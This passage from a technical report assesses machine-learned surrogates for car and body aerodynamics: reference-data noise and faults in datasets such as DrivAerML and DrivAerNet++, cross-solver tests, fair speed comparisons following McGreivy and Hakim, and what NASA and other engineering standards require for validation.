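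The forces are less certain than the velocities. In the five cases that converged steadily, the drag-like force differed from its extrapolated value by 1.4% to 23%. On one streamlined body, the thinner wall layer reduced the share of the surface with smooth flow from 30% to 11%, and the force changed by 36%. A surrogate that matches the original force on that body to within 2% has learned the effect of a particular mesh as well as the physics.

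AeroZoo's comparison leaves out the first error, which only experiments can measure. Sharpe and colleagues did test one modelling choice, the turbulence in the incoming air. Varying it changed the force by 1% to 2% on two bodies and by 27% on a third. These uncertainties are too small to matter much for the enclosures withheld from training, where ISLA was no better than assuming uniform flow.

### Averaging noise in DrivAerML

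The DrivAerML saloons come from a more detailed kind of simulation, which computes the large eddies instead of averaging over them. The pressure at each point therefore fluctuates, and the dataset stores its average over 1.7 to 4.3 seconds. A different stretch of the same flow would give a slightly different average. The size of this noise is roughly

noise ≈ σ·√(2τ/T)

where σ is the size of the fluctuations, τ is how long a fluctuation typically lasts, and T is the length of the averaging window. Sharpe and colleagues take τ as 14 milliseconds, and σ is about 16% of the size of the pressure field. A window of 2.4 seconds then gives noise of about 1.7%. With other plausible values of τ, they get between 0.8% and 2.5%. Halving the noise would take a window four times as long.

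No surrogate can predict this noise from the shape of the car. Sharpe and colleagues trained Transolver on up to 400 cars and fitted a curve to its pressure error as the number of cars increased. The best model had an error of 3.9%, and the curve levels off at 3.1%, which is within a factor of 1.8 of the estimated noise. Even unlimited data might therefore lower the best error on this dataset by only about a fifth, whereas surrogates on AeroZoo have much more room to improve.

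The noise does not yet account for most of the error. It is unrelated to the prediction, so its square adds to the square of the model's own error, and removing noise of 1.7% from an error of 3.9% leaves √(3.9² − 1.7²) ≈ 3.5%. The error floor is also uncertain, because a power law with no floor fits better when the fit uses only the training sets of at least 100 cars. Starting from the best error, the curve with a floor predicts an error of about 3.5% after training on 1,600 cars and the power law predicts about 3.1%, so a larger set of the same saloons could show which is right.

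### Testing against another solver's cars

PhysicsX also tested its surrogates across SHIFT-SUV, DrivAerNet++ and PXNetCar, three datasets made with different solver setups. The SHIFT-SUV solver computes the large eddies, while the solvers for the other two datasets use turbulence models for eddies of all sizes. The test cars are the base shapes that PhysicsX had already withheld from training.

| Training data | Source of the test cars | Drag rank correlation |
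|---|---|---|
| SHIFT-SUV | SHIFT-SUV | 0.83 |
| SHIFT-SUV | PXNetCar | 0.58 |
| SHIFT-SUV | DrivAerNet++ | 0.08 |
| DrivAerNet++ | DrivAerNet++ | 0.69 |
| All three | DrivAerNet++ | 0.74 |

The surrogate trained on SHIFT-SUV ranked the DrivAerNet++ cars almost at random, while the surrogate trained on all three datasets with source labels ranked them about as well as on any other test of that kind.

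These tests changed the car shapes and the solver together, as PhysicsX acknowledges. The first surrogate was trained on estate versions of a single sport utility vehicle, so it might have ranked ordinary cars badly even if the same solver had produced both datasets. The combined training set added thousands of cars from DrivAerNet++ along with that dataset's solver results. A constant difference in drag between the two solvers could not explain the failure, because it would leave the ranking unchanged.

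Another result points more clearly to the solver setup. Sport utility vehicles make up 17% of PXNetCar's base designs, yet the surrogate trained on PXNetCar had a pressure error of 55% on SHIFT-SUV's test cars, compared with 39% on its own test cars. The surrogate trained on SHIFT-SUV's single estate car had an error of under 10% on SHIFT-SUV's test cars. PXNetCar's variety of shapes did not make up for its different setup, although the two sets of training cars also differ in how closely they resemble the test cars.

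PhysicsX suggests simulating the same cars in several solvers, which would separate the two effects. It has also not yet tested the combined surrogate on a solver absent from training, which would have no label. A company with its own solver setup would need to simulate at least a few cars with it before relying on someone else's surrogate.

### Faults in the reference data

A dataset can be wrong even when the solver is accurate, because errors can enter when a program stores or converts the results. PhysicsX found two problems with wall shear stress, the friction per unit area, in DrivAerNet++. On every car, its sign is the opposite of the usual convention. For the estates and notchbacks, the simulations covered only half the car, and the program that mirrored the results onto the other half reflected the friction vectors incorrectly.

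The reversed sign may be only a convention. AeroZoo follows the solver OpenFOAM in storing the force that the wall exerts on the air, the opposite of the force that the air exerts on the wall. An engineer who doesn't know this could add the friction drag with the wrong sign. For a car with a pressure drag of 0.25 and a friction drag of 0.03, the total would then be 0.22 instead of 0.28.

A held-out test within the dataset cannot reveal either problem, because the training and test cars share both. PhysicsX corrected both before training. It did not measure how much the corrections matter or retrain the published surrogates on the corrected data, so its friction errors on DrivAerNet++ are not comparable with those of the published surrogates.

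Some simple checks catch faults of this kind. An engineer can compute the drag from the stored fields and compare it with the force the solver reported. PhysicsX also rejects any simulation whose pressure coefficient exceeds 1, which is impossible in such flows. AeroZoo's latest release replaces faulty surface pieces in 3,396 of its problems to close gaps. Gaps matter because a uniform pressure exerts no net force on a closed body but does on one with a hole.

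### Comparing speed at equal accuracy

A solver's accuracy also affects how fast a surrogate appears to be, because a less accurate solver can run much faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) require a fair comparison to match the learned model and the solver on either accuracy or running time, and to use a solver whose method is efficient for the problem.

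A made-up example shows why the first rule matters. A solver for a two-dimensional, time-dependent flow takes 100 seconds and has an error of 0.05%. A surrogate takes 0.1 seconds and has an error of 3.2%, so it seems to be 1,000 times as fast. If the solver's error grows with the square of the cell width, making the cells eight times as wide raises its error to 3.2%, the same as the surrogate's. The solver then needs 1/64 as many cells and, with time steps eight times as long, 1/512 of the work. It finishes in about 0.2 seconds, so the surrogate is only about twice as fast at equal error.

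McGreivy and Hakim searched for papers up to April 2023 in which researchers used machine learning to solve equations related to fluids and compared its speed with a standard solver's. The researchers claimed to beat the solver in 76 papers, 60 of which broke at least one of the rules. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, and the solver won seven. The table shows four of the ten.

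| Learned model | Original result | Result with a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet, a quantity carried along by a steady flow | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Learned correction to a coarse flow solver | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Learned solver for the Poisson equation | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

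In the first row, the original comparison used a solver mesh of 256 by 256 cells. The stronger solver matched the network's accuracy with only 7 by 7 cells, using a more detailed description of the flow inside each one.

McGreivy and Hakim wrote to the researchers whose papers they had judged and received 15 replies about 23 papers. Seven respondents agreed with their judgments, six disagreed and two supplied further information. McGreivy and Hakim changed seven table entries as a result. The team behind the 80-fold claim later tested a more efficient solver and also found it faster than a similar learned solver.

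Unfavourable results seem to go unreported. In a sample of 232 abstracts that gave experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones. A new method will therefore probably do worse on a different problem than its paper suggests.

The figure of 60 in 76 does not apply directly to the car and bracket surrogates that engineers use, because McGreivy and Hakim left out solid mechanics and simulations that use turbulence models, which include most of the car datasets. Their rules still apply to these surrogates. The ML4CFD competition broke the first rule when it awarded speed points, because it timed the solver at full accuracy and the surrogates at their own lower accuracy. Lei and colleagues followed that rule when they started a solver from a surrogate's prediction, because the runs with and without that prediction had to reach the same convergence target.

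Later benchmarks often do not address speed. Sharpe and colleagues compare AeroZoo's surrogates with one another and with a uniform-flow assumption, but not with a coarse solver run. They do allow entrants to use a low-compute solver inside their model if they report how much compute it uses, which would be a useful starting point for such a comparison.

McGreivy and Hakim also recommend reporting how many predictions a team must make before a surrogate saves time overall. Rearranged, their formula is

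N = (C_data + C_train) / (t_B · (1 − 1/s))

where C_data and C_train are the costs of the training data and the training, t_B is the solver's time per case at the surrogate's accuracy, and s is the speed-up over that solver. Suppose the training data took 1,000 detailed runs and the training itself cost little. If the surrogate is 1,000 times as fast as a detailed run, it seems to pay for itself after about 1,000 predictions. If a coarser run with the surrogate's accuracy takes a tenth of the time, the true figure is about 10,100.

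### What engineering standards require

Engineering organisations had rules for judging simulations before learned models became common, and NASA's rules now cover both. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) requires engineers to verify and validate every model it covers and to record the range of conditions over which they did so. It recommends, but does not require, recording estimates of numerical error, such as those from refining a mesh. The standard is binding when a NASA programme adopts it, and NASA strongly recommends it for models that support critical decisions.

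NASA (2026) states in the handbook that accompanies the standard that surrogates "take on all the assumptions and limitations" of the simulations used to build them and add their own. A machine-learned surrogate used for a critical decision has to pass the same credibility and risk assessments as any other model. NASA asks for evidence about where the training data came from, whether they cover both normal and abnormal conditions, and whether the model has picked up coincidental patterns. Engineers also have to test the model on validation data independent of the training data.

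Validation compares a model with physical experiments, though NASA also accepts a comparison with an alternative to the real system, such as a prototype. The handbook's request for independent data to validate surrogates is less clear, since it could mean either new measurements or held-out simulations. Held-out simulations alone would not meet the standard's definition of validation.

Other organisations have less to offer on learned models. The engineering society ASME has long had standards for simulations of solids and fluids. Its *Committee Meetings Schedule* for May 2026 also lists VVUQ 70, a subcommittee on artificial intelligence and machine-learning models. Its chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has given a talk on how to judge such models, *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. In *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based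 Surrogate Model Predictions*, Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024) wrote that evidence for a surrogate's credibility did not yet have a standard form. They assessed both a CFD simulation of an airfoil and the neural network they used in its place.

NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, limits its book of validation guidelines to physics-based models, and the European aerospace document *Verification and validation of numerical models and simulations* has a similar limit. Sandia National Laboratories has extended its own procedure for simulations to machine learning. The extended procedure begins with evidence that the data are credible, because a learned model depends on its data much more than a conventional simulation does. This step should catch faults like the incorrectly reflected friction in DrivAerNet++.

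Good experiments are scarce even for ordinary simulations, and NAFEMS notes that engineers often have to validate against other kinds of evidence. Engineers can compare the solver with a few careful experiments and the surrogate with many solver runs. The surrogate's predictions then have experimental support only where the two sets of tests overlap. If wind-tunnel tests support the solver only for saloons, a surrogate trained on saloons and vans has no experimental support for its van predictions, even if its held-out error on vans is close to zero.
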